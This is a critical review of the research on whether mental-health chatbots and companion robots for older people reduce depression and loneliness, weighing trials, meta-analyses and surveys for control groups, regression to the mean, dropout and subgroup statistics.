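Newer systems use a language model, so users can write whatever they like and get a reply that fits, but developers have to keep the model within clinical limits. A Dartmouth College team trained its chatbot, Therabot, on simulated CBT dialogues written by experts. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026) instead instructed their chatbot to acknowledge feelings, help people set goals and suggest short coping exercises,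 but not to diagnose anyone or prescribe what they should do. A separate program scanned each conversation for signs of danger and alerted clinicians, who read the transcript within two hours. The program raised 10 alerts among 125 users over two weeks, and the clinicians decided that none required a phone call.

A mental-health chatbot is meant to help users recover and stop needing it, whereas a companion chatbot offers a relationship with no planned end. In practice the two overlap, because people can become fond of a chatbot that treats them. Therabot's users rated their working alliance with it (their personal bond and their agreement on the goals and tasks of therapy) about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a human therapist.

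### Improvement without a comparison group

In Graupensperger and colleagues' study, users improved by 0.32 SD in both depression and anxiety over two weeks, and the people with the worst symptoms improved most. Someone who started with a depression score of 15 was predicted to improve by 0.84 SD. This looks promising for people with more serious depression, but regression to the mean produces the same pattern, and there was no comparison group to rule it out. The researchers, who work for the chatbot's developer, describe the results as exploratory.

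*A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression* gives an idea of how much people can improve without treatment. Its control group spent 10 minutes on an educational programme unrelated to mental health. Four weeks later, their PHQ-9 scores had fallen by an average of 3 points, or 0.58 SD. That is nearly twice the improvement among Graupensperger and colleagues' chatbot users, although over a period twice as long.

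Following people for longer doesn't show whether they would have improved without the chatbot. Malgaroli (2025) followed 305 users of a mental-health language model for up to 10 weeks but had no control group. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026), in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, observed users of a chatbot called Clare for eight weeks. Those users had found Clare themselves and were highly distressed when they started, so many would probably have felt better two months later anyway.

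### Six to eight weeks: Fido and Therabot

In *Effectiveness of a Web-based and Mobile Therapy Chatbot*, Karkosz, Szymański and colleagues (2024) tested Fido, a Polish chatbot that combines menus with software that recognises what users are trying to say. They recruited 81 adults aged 18 to 35 with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, none of whom was in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. Half used Fido for two weeks. The others read chapters of *Mind Over Mood*, a CBT workbook that teaches many of the same exercises.

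Both groups improved, and neither improved significantly more than the other. Average PHQ-9 scores fell from 10.0 to 7.6 with Fido and from 11.9 to 9.1 with the book. A month later they were 7.2 and 9.5, but only 59 of the 81 participants remained in the analysis by then. Participants could also keep using Fido or the book during that month, so the follow-up doesn't show that the improvement would have lasted without either.

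With about 34 people in each group after two weeks, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.7 SD, so a large advantage for Fido is unlikely but a modest one is possible. Fido's users spent an average of 79 minutes on the exercises, against 118 for readers, which Karkosz and colleagues count in the chatbot's favour. Spending less time is an advantage only if the exercises caused the improvement, and they may not have, because the fall of 2 or 3 points was no larger than the one in the megastudy's control group.

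The researchers have an argument against regression to the mean. Participants' depression and worry scores hardly changed between the screening survey and the start of the trial, when unusually high screening scores should have begun to drop. Hope, the researchers' attention and regular reminders could still have helped both groups.

Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau got a much more favourable result with Therabot in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (*NEJM AI*, 2025). Their trial included 210 adults who reported clinically significant symptoms of depression, generalised anxiety or an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them access to Therabot and put the other 104 on an eight-week waiting list. They prompted the Therabot group to use it every day for the first four weeks, then let them use it without prompts for the next four.

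Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that after four weeks, PHQ-9 depression scores had fallen by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. The 3.5-point difference is about 0.7 SD if scores in the sample had an SD of 5. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) puts the improvement in depression at 51%, but that figure includes improvement that would have happened without Therabot, since the waiting-list group improved more than two-fifths as much as the Therabot group.

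At eight weeks, symptoms were still lower in the Therabot group than in the waiting-list group. The benefit had lasted without daily prompts, but everyone in the Therabot group still had access to the chatbot, so this doesn't show whether the benefit would last without it. The comparison then ended because the waiting-list group received Therabot too.

The trials had different comparison groups, which probably explains part of the difference in their results. Fido was compared with a good workbook, and Therabot with a waiting list. People on a waiting list know that help is coming and may put off looking for it elsewhere, while people given a new app have a reason to feel hopeful. Therabot's users were also more severely ill, so they had more room to improve, and they talked to it for an average of six hours. Heinz and colleagues recommend that the next trial include an active comparison.

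Staff also supervised Therabot closely, stepping in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies such as medical advice. The researchers warn that generative AI without a clinician's oversight can become dangerous for someone in crisis. Their result therefore applies to a chatbot supervised by clinicians, which few people get when they download an app.

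### Three months and beyond

The broadest evidence on lasting benefit comes from *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which pooled 29 randomised trials of 5,686 adults with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. Its measure, Hedges' g, is also in SDs, with a slight correction for small trials. Negative figures mean the chatbot group did better, and brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

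| When researchers measured symptoms | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| End of treatment | −0.55 (−0.70 to −0.40), 27 trials | −0.26 (−0.37 to −0.14), 25 trials |
| Any later follow-up | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.09), 9 trials | −0.19 (−0.43 to 0.04), 8 trials |
| Follow-up under 3 months | −0.36 (−0.77 to 0.06), 5 trials | −0.06 (−0.21 to 0.09), 4 trials |
| Follow-up of 3 months or more | −0.28 (−0.74 to 0.17), 4 trials | −0.32 (−0.84 to 0.21), 4 trials |

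If the standard deviation is 5 points, the advantage in depression would be nearly 3 points on the PHQ-9 at the end of treatment and about 1.6 points at follow-up. Most of the trials in the first row had no usable follow-up, and those that did may have had smaller effects from the start, so the difference doesn't show that two-fifths of the benefit wears off.

The estimate for three months or more is −0.28 and not statistically significant, but four trials seem too few to tell whether the benefit lasts. The true effect after three months could be substantial or zero. Gong and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that effects don't reach significance at follow-up, whether short or long. However, the estimate is close to the one for shorter follow-ups, and all nine trials together give a significant result.

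Chatbots also differ in how much they help. Gong and colleagues calculated a prediction interval, which estimates the range of effects to expect in new, similar trials. For depression at follow-up, it runs from −0.93 to 0.29, so one chatbot might help a great deal and another not at all. The researchers rated the certainty of the follow-up evidence as low for depression and very low for anxiety. The longest follow-up in their review was six months, and only one trial followed people for that long.

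The benefits are smaller in other reviews. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, combined 10 trials and found an effect of −0.40 on depression and almost none on anxiety. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of earlier reviews, includes an analysis of 18 trials in which the combined effect on depression was only −0.26. The estimates differ partly because the reviewers included different trials.

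Yuan, Dong and colleagues did not combine the follow-up results, because there were too few and they were measured at different times. Two of the trials they reviewed followed participants for three months after treatment. One had 80 participants with irritable bowel syndrome, and the other had 23 Italian workers, of whom only eight used the chatbot.

Newer technology hasn't clearly improved the results. Gong and colleagues found similar effects on depression for chatbots that follow fixed rules (−0.59) and those that use some form of AI (−0.52). In *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a meta-analysis of studies in adolescents and young adults, the estimated effect of generative chatbots was potentially large but too uncertain to be statistically significant. Only two of Yuan, Dong and colleagues' 10 trials used generative chatbots, so most of the evidence predates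 the systems people use now.

### Do the gains outlast use, and does more use help?

Taking the chatbot away is the clearest way to find out whether a benefit outlasts use. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* comes close to this test, because its participants had only one chatbot session while waiting for eating disorder treatment. Anxiety in the chatbot group fell over the first month and did not change significantly over the next two. By three months it had dropped from the severe to the moderate range, while the control group's anxiety was still in the severe range.

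The result for depression was weaker. Depression fell significantly in the chatbot group and not in the control group, but the difference between the groups was not significant. Both groups were still moderately depressed at three months. The analysis also included only about 60 people. Still, the trial shows that a chatbot can have a benefit without daily use, which is plausible if people learn a skill they can keep using. By contrast, the relief from a companion chatbot in De Freitas and colleagues' week-long experiment had apparently gone by the next day.

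There is little evidence that continued use helps further after the first weeks. In Gong and colleagues' review, the effect on depression was −0.49 in trials of one to four weeks, −0.61 in those of five to eight weeks and −0.78 in those of nine to 16 weeks. This is weak evidence of a growing benefit because the differences were not significant, the longest group had only three trials, and the trials tested different chatbots on different people. There was no such trend for anxiety.

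Neither the Therabot trial nor the Fido trial randomly assigned some users to stop, as Zhao and colleagues did with AI assistants.

A year-long study is possible. *Long-Term Effectiveness of Unguided Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy on Major Depressive Disorder* followed 317 Chinese adults with major depression for 12 months after randomly assigning them to an online course or an eight-week waiting list. The course was not a chatbot, but it had a similar purpose and used no therapist. About a third of the participants were missing after a year. The people on the waiting list were also offered the course after eight weeks, so there was no untreated group for the rest of the year. Many depressive episodes end within a year without treatment, so it is hard to know how much of any later recovery was due to the course.

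### People with long-standing illness

Few of these trials selected people by how long they had been unwell. Fido's participants qualified by their score on a depression or worry questionnaire, so a student having a bad term and a woman in her tenth year of depression could both have joined. They might respond very differently, because the student would probably recover without the chatbot, while the woman may already have tried CBT without success.

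Trials with diagnosed patients are even rarer. Yuan, Dong and colleagues classify only three of their 10 samples as clinical: women who had recently given birth, people with irritable bowel syndrome, and people with panic symptoms. Even that count is doubtful, because according to Gong and colleagues, the postpartum trial included women who had no symptoms of depression or anxiety when they joined.

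There is more evidence on people who have a physical illness as well as depression or anxiety. About half of Gong and colleagues' trials involved participants with another condition, such as arthritis, diabetes, frequent headaches or irritable bowel syndrome. Chatbots reduced depression about as much in these trials (−0.57) as in trials of people with depression or anxiety alone (−0.54), and they reduced anxiety more (−0.41 against −0.15). This suggests that a chronic illness doesn't stop people from benefiting, at least in the short term. But the first group of trials also included people with stress or attention problems, so the result isn't specific to chronic illness. The two groups of trials may also have differed in other ways.

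*App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health* compared Woebot with a specialised chatbot called Tinnibot and a waiting list over two months. The 105 participants had tinnitus, a persistent ringing or buzzing in the ears that often lasts for years.

| Group | PHQ-9 at the start | PHQ-9 after two months |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | 9.3 | 9.6 |
| Woebot | 10.0 | 8.1 |
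| Tinnibot | 12.0 | 8.9 |

People on the waiting list did not improve, as one might expect when the cause of their distress persists. This makes the improvement in the other groups more convincing than it would be among people whose distress was temporary. Tinnibot users improved more, but part of the difference may be regression to the mean, since they started out more depressed.

For someone with recurrent depression, the important outcome is often whether and when they relapse. A person who is well in March may relapse in November, so a trial that stops at eight weeks can't show whether a chatbot prevents relapse, and even a six-month trial would miss many relapses.

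### People who are waiting for care or can't get it

A chatbot can be useful to someone who has no therapist, even if it is not as good as one. Nicholas Jacobson, who led Therabot's development, estimates that the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). He says there is no replacement for in-person care, but hopes software can help people outside the mental-health care system.

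For these people, a waiting list is a realistic comparison, because they would otherwise be waiting. The trial with eating-disorder patients is the most direct evidence, and it found some relief from anxiety but no clear effect on depression. Karkosz and colleagues and Graupensperger and colleagues both excluded people in therapy, so their participants weren't getting it either. But many of those participants may not have wanted therapy, and they may differ from people who asked for it and were turned away.

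A chatbot might also help people find care. When Karkosz and colleagues asked 16 of Fido's users about side effects, the most prominent positive effect was that it had encouraged them to start traditional therapy. The symptom scores would not measure this, and it could matter more to someone with long-standing depression than a 2-point drop in those scores.

### Does loneliness improve along with symptoms?

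In the Fido trial, depression, anxiety and life satisfaction improved in both groups, but loneliness did not change significantly in either the first two weeks or the month that followed. This doesn't support the idea that people who become less depressed will go out more and feel less lonely. Karkosz and colleagues suggest that loneliness may change more slowly than depression, which would make their trial too short to detect an effect.

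Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, found the reverse. They tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot, Sunnie, talks with users about their mood and suggests activities such as keeping a journal, going for a walk or paying someone a compliment. In the study, 486 students at three American colleges either used the app for six weeks or went on a waiting list. The researchers asked the app group to use it at least twice a week, and these students used it on 3.5 days on average.

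Loneliness fell over the term among both students with the app and those on the waiting list, but slightly faster among those with the app (β = −0.03). Students with the app also gained a little in positive mood, belonging and resilience. Their depression, anxiety and stress did not improve significantly more than in the waiting-list group. The students weren't selected for having symptoms, so many had little room to improve.

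The effect on loneliness is very small and the evidence for it is weak. Six of the main outcomes were statistically significant, but their p-values were all between 0.02 and 0.05, so modest changes to the analysis could have made some of them non-significant. The comparison group was on a waiting list, so some of the benefit could have come from having any new activity. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish. De Freitas, who ran the experiments with Jessie, advises the company and owns shares in it.

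If the effect is real, it may come more from the activities Sunnie suggested than from its company. Cachia and colleagues suspect that the suggestions to contact other people made the difference. That would fit the experiment by Dunn and colleagues in which rehearsing a difficult conversation with an AI made people more likely to have it. But the students who used Flourish got the chatbot and the activities together, so the trial can't separate their effects.

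### Do people who stay engaged improve more?

Developers and researchers often assume that people who use a mental-health chatbot more will benefit more. In the Fido trial, people who said they had used it more often were less lonely after two weeks (a correlation of −0.48). When Karkosz and colleagues split the users into two groups by reported use, only the frequent users had become less lonely, by 0.44 SD. They had not planned this analysis, and the frequent group had just 17 people. They also relied on users' own estimates of how often they had used Fido, because they couldn't link its records to individual questionnaires.

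Even a strong link between use and improvement wouldn't show that use caused the improvement. Suppose that a chatbot has no effect, and that 50 of its 100 users happen to recover within two weeks. Forty of those 50 keep using it because they now have the energy for its exercises, but only 20 of the other 50 do. Two-thirds of the people who stayed have recovered, compared with a quarter of those who left, so the chatbot seems to help people who keep using it. The same chatbot would seem harmful if people deleted the app once they felt better and those who were getting worse used it every night.

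There is some evidence that people with worse symptoms are more likely to drop out. In *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, 51 of 285 participants were missing at the one-month follow-up, and significantly more of them came from the chatbot group than from the control group. The 51 dropouts started with average scores of 9.6 on the PHQ-9 and 11.2 on the GAD-7, compared with 7.0 and 7.3 among people who stayed. The researchers didn't ask them why they left. Some may have found the chatbot useless, and others may have been too depressed to continue.

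Graupensperger and colleagues found no link between participants' initial symptoms and whether they dropped out. But only 5% dropped out, and the researchers paid participants up to $275. Payment may keep depressed people in a study when they would otherwise have stopped using the app.

Users described as "engaged" may also use a chatbot very little. Tess's users used its depression modules over an average of 46 days but spent only about 25 minutes in conversation with them. In Gong and colleagues' review, people used their chatbots on about 13 days out of 28, and completion rates ranged from 3% to 94%. On average, 22% of participants dropped out, and researchers in 16 of the 29 trials analysed only the people who finished.

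Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing everyone assigned to a chatbot with everyone assigned to something else, provided they can still reach the people who stop using the chatbot. To learn whether more use helps, they would also have to vary use at random, for example by sending reminders to half of the users. But reminders may not be enough, since people who received notifications in the trial of topic-based chatbots were not significantly less likely to drop out than people who didn't.

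## Do older people gain from long use of a conversational companion?

Many older people enjoy talking to a companion device, and some keep one for a year or more. It is uncertain whether the device makes them less lonely or depressed over that time. The best trial lasted only four weeks, and human operators wrote the robot's replies. Most of the longer studies had no comparison group.

### Why older people are a separate case

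An 85-year-old widow who can't leave home without help will usually have much more trouble finding new company than a student who has lost touch with friends. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) names bereavement, limited mobility and changes in the household as reasons why older people have fewer chances to see others. A chatbot may displace less human company for older people in this position, because it mostly fills hours they would have spent alone.

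Care services also supply many of the devices. The best-known in South Korea is Hyodol, a soft doll dressed as a child, which talks to its owner like a grandchild. It reminds people to eat and take their medicine, asks about their mood and pain, and sends the answers to relatives and welfare staff. In the symposium *Effects of companion robots for socially isolated older adults*, Shin and Jeon reported that healthcare institutions had distributed over 90% of the nearly 6,000 dolls with public funding. Unlike Character.AI users, someone who receives a Hyodol may therefore also get training, visits and a person who checks on them.

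### Hyodol at three months and at six

In *Socially Assistive Humanoid Robots* (2022), Othelia Lee and colleagues followed 180 poor and socially isolated older South Koreans who received a companion doll. After three months, they had fewer depressive symptoms and a better health-related quality of life. Both improvements had disappeared by six months.

This looks like a novelty effect, in which enthusiasm for a new device fades as people get used to it. Regression to the mean is a poor explanation because it would have left the scores at their lower level. But the study took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the summary mentions no comparison group, so a harder second half of the year could also have cancelled out a real benefit.

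People can stay fond of the doll for longer than that. Lee's team interviewed 12 people who had kept theirs for an average of 18 months, and all of them treated it as a family member or friend. According to the symposium, users were well aware that the doll was artificial.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, got a better result at about six months. Their 278 participants, aged 81 on average, lived in rural and medically underserved areas; 93% lived alone and 80% had lost a spouse. Depression scores fell from 6.7 to 5.1 on a 15-point scale, and loneliness scores from 44.0 to 41.3 on the 20-item UCLA scale. The number of participants at high risk of depression fell from 92 to 51.

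The two studies conflict, perhaps because Jung's participants received other help along with the doll. They started receiving home care at about the same time, and researchers interviewed and counselled them by video. The participants also answered the first survey in winter and the second between July and November, when some of them would probably have felt better anyway. Jung and colleagues had no control group and acknowledge these problems. Sample size is an unlikely reason for the conflict, because Lee's study was large enough to detect a fall as big as the one Jung and colleagues report, if most of its 180 participants stayed.

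The doll may also do little for people who are seriously depressed. Neither depression nor loneliness changed significantly among the 14 participants whom clinicians diagnosed with significant depressive symptoms, although a benefit could easily go undetected in a group that small.

The controlled studies of such robots are short. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, half of whom had a care robot. Loneliness, isolation and depression improved more in the robot group. This is encouraging, but Lee's participants were also doing well after three months, so a two-month study may be too short to show whether the gains last.

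A six-week study from the symposium is harder to interpret. Nine people with very mild cognitive impairment used Hyodol, and their average depression score fell from 4.67 to 2.78. In the control group it rose from 1.71 to 2.86. The groups ended with similar scores, as they would if both had moved back towards a common average.

### Five women over 18 months

Nagata, Satake and colleagues (2026), in *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot*, followed people for much longer. They installed RoBoHoN, Sharp's small talking robot, in the homes of five Japanese women aged 85 to 90. All five lived alone and had either mild cognitive impairment or psychosis that had begun late in life. The study ended in November 2022, so the robot conversed much less well than today's chatbots.

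| Woman | Loneliness before (20 to 80) | At 4 months | At 18 months | Depression before and at 18 months (0 to 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, aged 87 | 51 | 43 | 48 | 6, then 11 |
| 2, aged 85 | 39 | 44 | 35 | 1, then 4 |
| 3, aged 90 | 45 | 29 | 33 | 2, then 2 |
| 4, aged 85 | 47 | 42 | 45 | 2, then 3 |
| 5, aged 86 | 34 | 22 | 26 | 1, then 0 |

The first woman used the robot every day, and her daughter said it felt like a family member. But her depression score rose by 5 points, which her clinicians attributed to worsening kidney disease. The second woman made a cushion for the robot but sometimes felt it was watching her. Her depression rose during a period of conflict with people at her day centre.

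The third woman's loneliness fell the most. She liked the robot to tell her the date and weather when she greeted it in the morning, and said this gave her day a rhythm. The fourth said she forgot "about the bad things" while talking to it, but her scores barely changed. When the researchers replaced her robot with an identical-looking one, its count of days since first use restarted, which confused her.

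The fifth woman became less lonely, but she was also going to day care more often and seeing more of her family. She was the only one who did not want to keep the robot, because its conversation was repetitive.

All five women in the study by Nagata and colleagues were less lonely at the end than at the start. Their loneliness scores had fallen by an average of 7 points at four months and were still about 6 points below the starting level at the end. These figures are slightly more favourable than the paper's conclusion, which is that the women's scores showed no consistent improvement and that the early falls in loneliness did not last.

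The starting scores may be misleading, however, because the women had already tried the robot for two to five months, and the researchers then took it away for two months before the 18-month period began. If the women missed it, they would have been unusually lonely when they filled in the first questionnaire. Life may also have become more sociable after the worst of the pandemic. With five people and no comparison group, the series is much better evidence that frail older people will keep using a robot than that it helps them.

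### ElliQ's satisfied users

ElliQ is a tabletop robot that looks a little like a lamp. It starts conversations several times a day, suggests activities, gives reminders and makes video calls. Its maker, Intuition Robotics, has supplied it free to users through public agencies and healthcare organisations in the United States and Canada.

The main evaluation is *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024). Some of the team work for Intuition Robotics. The paper reports a survey of people who had used ElliQ for at least 30 days and had been registered with it for over nine months on average. Of the 173 respondents, 80% agreed that they felt less lonely when the robot was with them, and 56% agreed that it helped them connect with other people.

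These are opinions about the robot, not changes in loneliness scores. ElliQ itself asked the questions, which may have made it awkward to complain. The 105 people who did not respond had used the robot less. If none of them felt less lonely, the share who did would drop from 80% to 50%.

The company's own figures are higher. Intuition Robotics' *The Results Are In* claims that ElliQ reduced loneliness for 95.9% of respondents. The survey appears to be the same one, and the higher figure presumably includes people who agreed less strongly. A 2026 press release, *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients*, announced that Washington State would offer the robot through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. It reports that 95% of participants in a local pilot were less lonely, but also, without explaining the difference, that 43%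 felt "safer, less lonely, and less anxious" because of ElliQ.

Some users dislike a robot that speaks first. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites studies in which older people found this kind of behaviour intrusive or patronising. Broadbent and colleagues think ElliQ best suits people who live alone and don't consider themselves socially active.

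A randomised trial would be much more informative. Baycrest, a Canadian care centre for older people, registered one that compared ElliQ with a waiting list. The registry lists it as completed, but its results do not seem to have appeared. Broadbent told The Robot Report that a randomised trial was the next step. In October 2026, the University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB, 2026) was recruiting older people for another study of ElliQ.

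### Is it the conversation that helps?

In the strongest trial of a talking robot, people supplied the conversation. Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, randomly assigned 73 lonely people who lived alone in or near Tokyo to four weeks with a BOCCO emo robot or to no robot. The 68 who finished were 82 years old on average, and nearly all were women. Loneliness fell by 3.7 points with the robot and 0.6 without it, a difference of a little under 0.3 SD.

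Participants left spoken messages for BOCCO emo, and trained operators wrote replies for it to speak. Relatives could also send messages through it. Murayama and Takase argue that the result probably applies to automated robots because users describe both kinds of robot in similar ways. That is optimistic. The robot may have worked because of the operators, since students in the UBC trial became less lonely when they texted a person but not when they texted a chatbot.

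SECOM, a company that helps provide the service, funded the trial, and its staff handed out the questionnaires when they delivered and collected the robots. The researchers say the company had no part in the design or analysis. The final questionnaire came at the end of the four weeks, so the trial provides no evidence on whether the benefit lasted.

Loneliness can also fall with hardly any conversation. In *User-Friendly Chatbot to Mitigate the Psychological Stress of Older Adults*, Chou, Lin and colleagues (2024) gave 35 psychiatric outpatients in Taiwan a chatbot that asked about their mood, sleep and activities, mostly through buttons, and offered exercise videos. After at least four weeks, loneliness had fallen by 4 points among the 15 patients aged 65 or over, about as much as with BOCCO emo. It hardly changed among the younger patients. The study had no control group, but the result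 makes it plausible that a daily check-in helps even if the device can't discuss anything.

Jung and colleagues found some evidence that talking with the Hyodol doll helps. Depression scores fell by 4.7 points among the 21 people who started the most chats and by 1.0 among the 22 who started the fewest. Stroking the doll and using its songs and quizzes were not linked to improvement. As with mental-health chatbots, though, people may have chatted more because they felt better, rather than the reverse.

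The effects of reminders and company may be hard to separate. In *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots*, users of the Hyodol robot said its reminders about meals and medicine made them feel cared for. A person who called to ask whether they had eaten might have had the same effect.

The staff who support the device also matter. Shin and Jeon spent over 18 months observing how institutions used Hyodol, and found that the quality of care depended partly on the people who managed the doll and checked its data. Local governments usually bought it on two-year budgets, so support could end while the owner was still attached to it. Broadbent and colleagues say that ElliQ programmes need telephone support and technicians who can visit. People who see nobody from one week to the next may benefit most from the technician's visits.

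Researchers could separate the effects of conversation, reminders and novelty by giving every participant the same robot and the same number of visits. They would turn on conversation for a random half of the participants and reminders for an independently chosen random half, then follow everyone for a year. A benefit that came from novelty would shrink over time in every group.

### Older chatbot users in Guangzhou

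Chen and colleagues studied people who had found chatbots for themselves. In spring 2026 they surveyed 427 adults aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China, recruited through community health centres. In the previous three months, 168 had used a chatbot for company or reassurance, or to share their feelings, most often the general-purpose assistant Doubao. Only 16% of the sample lived alone.

The researchers measured loneliness on a scale from 3 to 9 and human connectedness on the six-item Lubben scale, from 0 to 30. They estimated the difference in loneliness between companionship users and everyone else at several levels of connectedness, after adjusting for age, health, bereavement, education and other circumstances.

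| Connectedness score | Loneliness, non-users | Loneliness, users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (fewer contacts) | 6.67 | 5.06 | −1.61 |
| 16 | 6.01 | 4.87 | −1.14 |
| 20 (more contacts) | 5.35 | 4.68 | −0.67 |

Chatbot users were less lonely than non-users at every level of social connectedness, and the gap was widest among people with few contacts. At average connectedness, the gap was about 0.7 SD, more than twice the effect of BOCCO emo with its human operators. It would be surprising if occasional chats with Doubao had such a large effect, especially as more than a third of users talked to a chatbot less than once a week.

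Some of the gap probably reflects who becomes a user. Users were better educated and more confident with smartphones. An isolated man who learns to use a new app at 75 may be more resourceful, and therefore less lonely, than an equally isolated man who doesn't. Chen and colleagues also point out that well-connected people have less loneliness to reduce, which could shrink the gap at the bottom of the table.

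Among users, however, each extra point on a five-point scale of emotional dependence was associated with 0.75 points more loneliness, even after adjustment for how often they used the chatbot and how many people they could turn to. As in the survey of ChatGPT users, the loneliness could have come before the dependence.

### Why might younger users differ?

In Zhang and colleagues' earlier survey of Character.AI users, using chatbots for companionship was associated with lower wellbeing, particularly among people with little human support. In Guangzhou, however, the people with the fewest contacts seemed to do best.

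The choice of comparison group, rather than age, may explain why the two studies conflict. Chen and colleagues compared users with non-users, while Zhang and colleagues compared Character.AI users with one another. When Chen and colleagues looked only at users, the more dependent ones were lonelier, which is closer to what Zhang and colleagues found. Researchers could test this explanation by asking younger and older people the same questions and including non-users of both ages. If it is right, the results should be similar in both age groups.

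Another possible explanation is that chatbot use displaces time with other people, and younger users may have more of that time to lose. Repeated surveys could record how people spent their evenings before they had a chatbot. If displacement matters, older people with friends nearby should lose contact much as younger people do, and housebound younger people should not.

Loneliness may also be more useful to younger people. It can push someone to join a club or call an old friend, and a chatbot that dulls loneliness could make this less likely. An older person whose friends have died may get the relief without giving up much. Researchers could test this by randomly offering a chatbot to isolated people of different ages and counting the new contacts they make over the next year.

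## Which lonely users do better and which do worse?

Researchers cannot yet predict from someone's personality or circumstances whether months of talking to a chatbot will help them. The evidence is better on the effects of particular uses, such as rehearsing a difficult conversation. Most of the evidence on friendships, personality and gender comes from one-time surveys of adults who were not selected for being lonely.

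### What a subgroup claim needs

Anyone who claims that chatbots help one group more than another has to test the difference between the two effects. Suppose a trial includes 200 very lonely people and 200 mildly lonely people, and half of each group gets a chatbot. A statistically significant effect in only one group would not be enough to show that the chatbot helped that group more.

| | Fall in loneliness due to the chatbot | Standard error | p-value |
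|---|---|---|---|
| Very lonely people | 0.30 SD | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Mildly lonely people | 0.20 SD | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Difference between the groups | 0.10 SD | 0.20 | 0.62 |

The standard error is roughly how much an estimate would vary by chance if someone repeated the trial many times. A difference of 0.10 SD between the groups is well within what chance would produce, so mildly lonely people may have benefited just as much as very lonely people. A researcher who looked at each group separately might wrongly report that the chatbot helps only very lonely people.

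The usual test adds an interaction term to the equation:

loneliness = a × chatbot use + b × characteristic + c × (chatbot use × characteristic) + everything else

Only c shows whether the link between chatbot use and loneliness depends on the characteristic. If the characteristic is neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel low, b shows whether neurotic people are lonelier than others, which they probably would be even if chatbots didn't exist.

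Testing whether chatbots affect some users differently from others takes a much larger sample than testing for an overall effect. A trial needs about 800 people for an 80% chance of detecting an overall effect of 0.2 SD. For the same chance of detecting a 0.2 SD difference in effect between two equal halves of the sample, it needs about 3,100, or nearly 9,000 if it compares the very lonely with everyone else and they make up only a tenth of the sample. Guingrich and Graziano's comparison of more and less vulnerable Replika users was far too small to detect a difference of that size.

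Ideally, researchers should also name the groups they expect to differ before they see the results. Someone who tests ten unrelated characteristics, none of which matters, has a 40% chance of finding at least one statistically significant interaction.

Lai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Depression and the use of conversational AI for companionship among college students*, surveyed 1,379 Chinese students once and tested whether the links between depression and chatbot use differed by gender. Students who were more depressed tended to be lonelier, and lonelier students used chatbots more for company. This indirect link through loneliness was 0.141 among men and −0.014 among women. The difference is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. The direct link between depression and chatbot use was stronger among women.

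Lai and colleagues suggest that men may find it easier to talk to a chatbot about their loneliness because others discourage them from showing vulnerability. That is possible, but the survey did not test it. The outcome was also how often students used a chatbot, not whether they felt better afterwards.

### Do people with few confidants fare differently?

The most detailed study of this question is Zhang and colleagues' earlier survey of Character.AI users. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) announced its publication in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. According to the manuscript the researchers posted online, the survey covered 1,131 American adults, 237 of whom also donated a total of 4,664 conversations. The study surveyed each person only once, so it can't show whether chatbot use changed anyone's wellbeing.

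Zhang and colleagues asked people how many relatives and friends they could talk to about private matters. Those with fewer confidants were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using Character.AI. The difference was about 3 percentage points for each standard deviation, which is noticeable given that only 11.8% of all users named companionship. People with fewer confidants also said they were more comfortable telling the characters personal things.

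Far more people used the characters for companionship than gave it as their main reason for using them. About half described a character with words such as "friend" or "partner", and 93% of those who donated conversations had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classified as companionship. The researchers therefore measured companionship in three ways: the main reason people gave, their descriptions of the relationship, and the content of the donated conversations.

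On all three measures, people who used the characters for company had lower wellbeing. An early version of the paper reported that this was especially true of people with little human support, but the revised analysis does not support that. The interaction between companionship as a main reason for use and number of confidants was 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.28), and the interaction for people's descriptions was close to zero. The apparent conflict with Chen and colleagues' survey in Guangzhou is therefore smaller than the early version suggested. In that survey, chatbot users with the fewest contacts did best relative to non-users.

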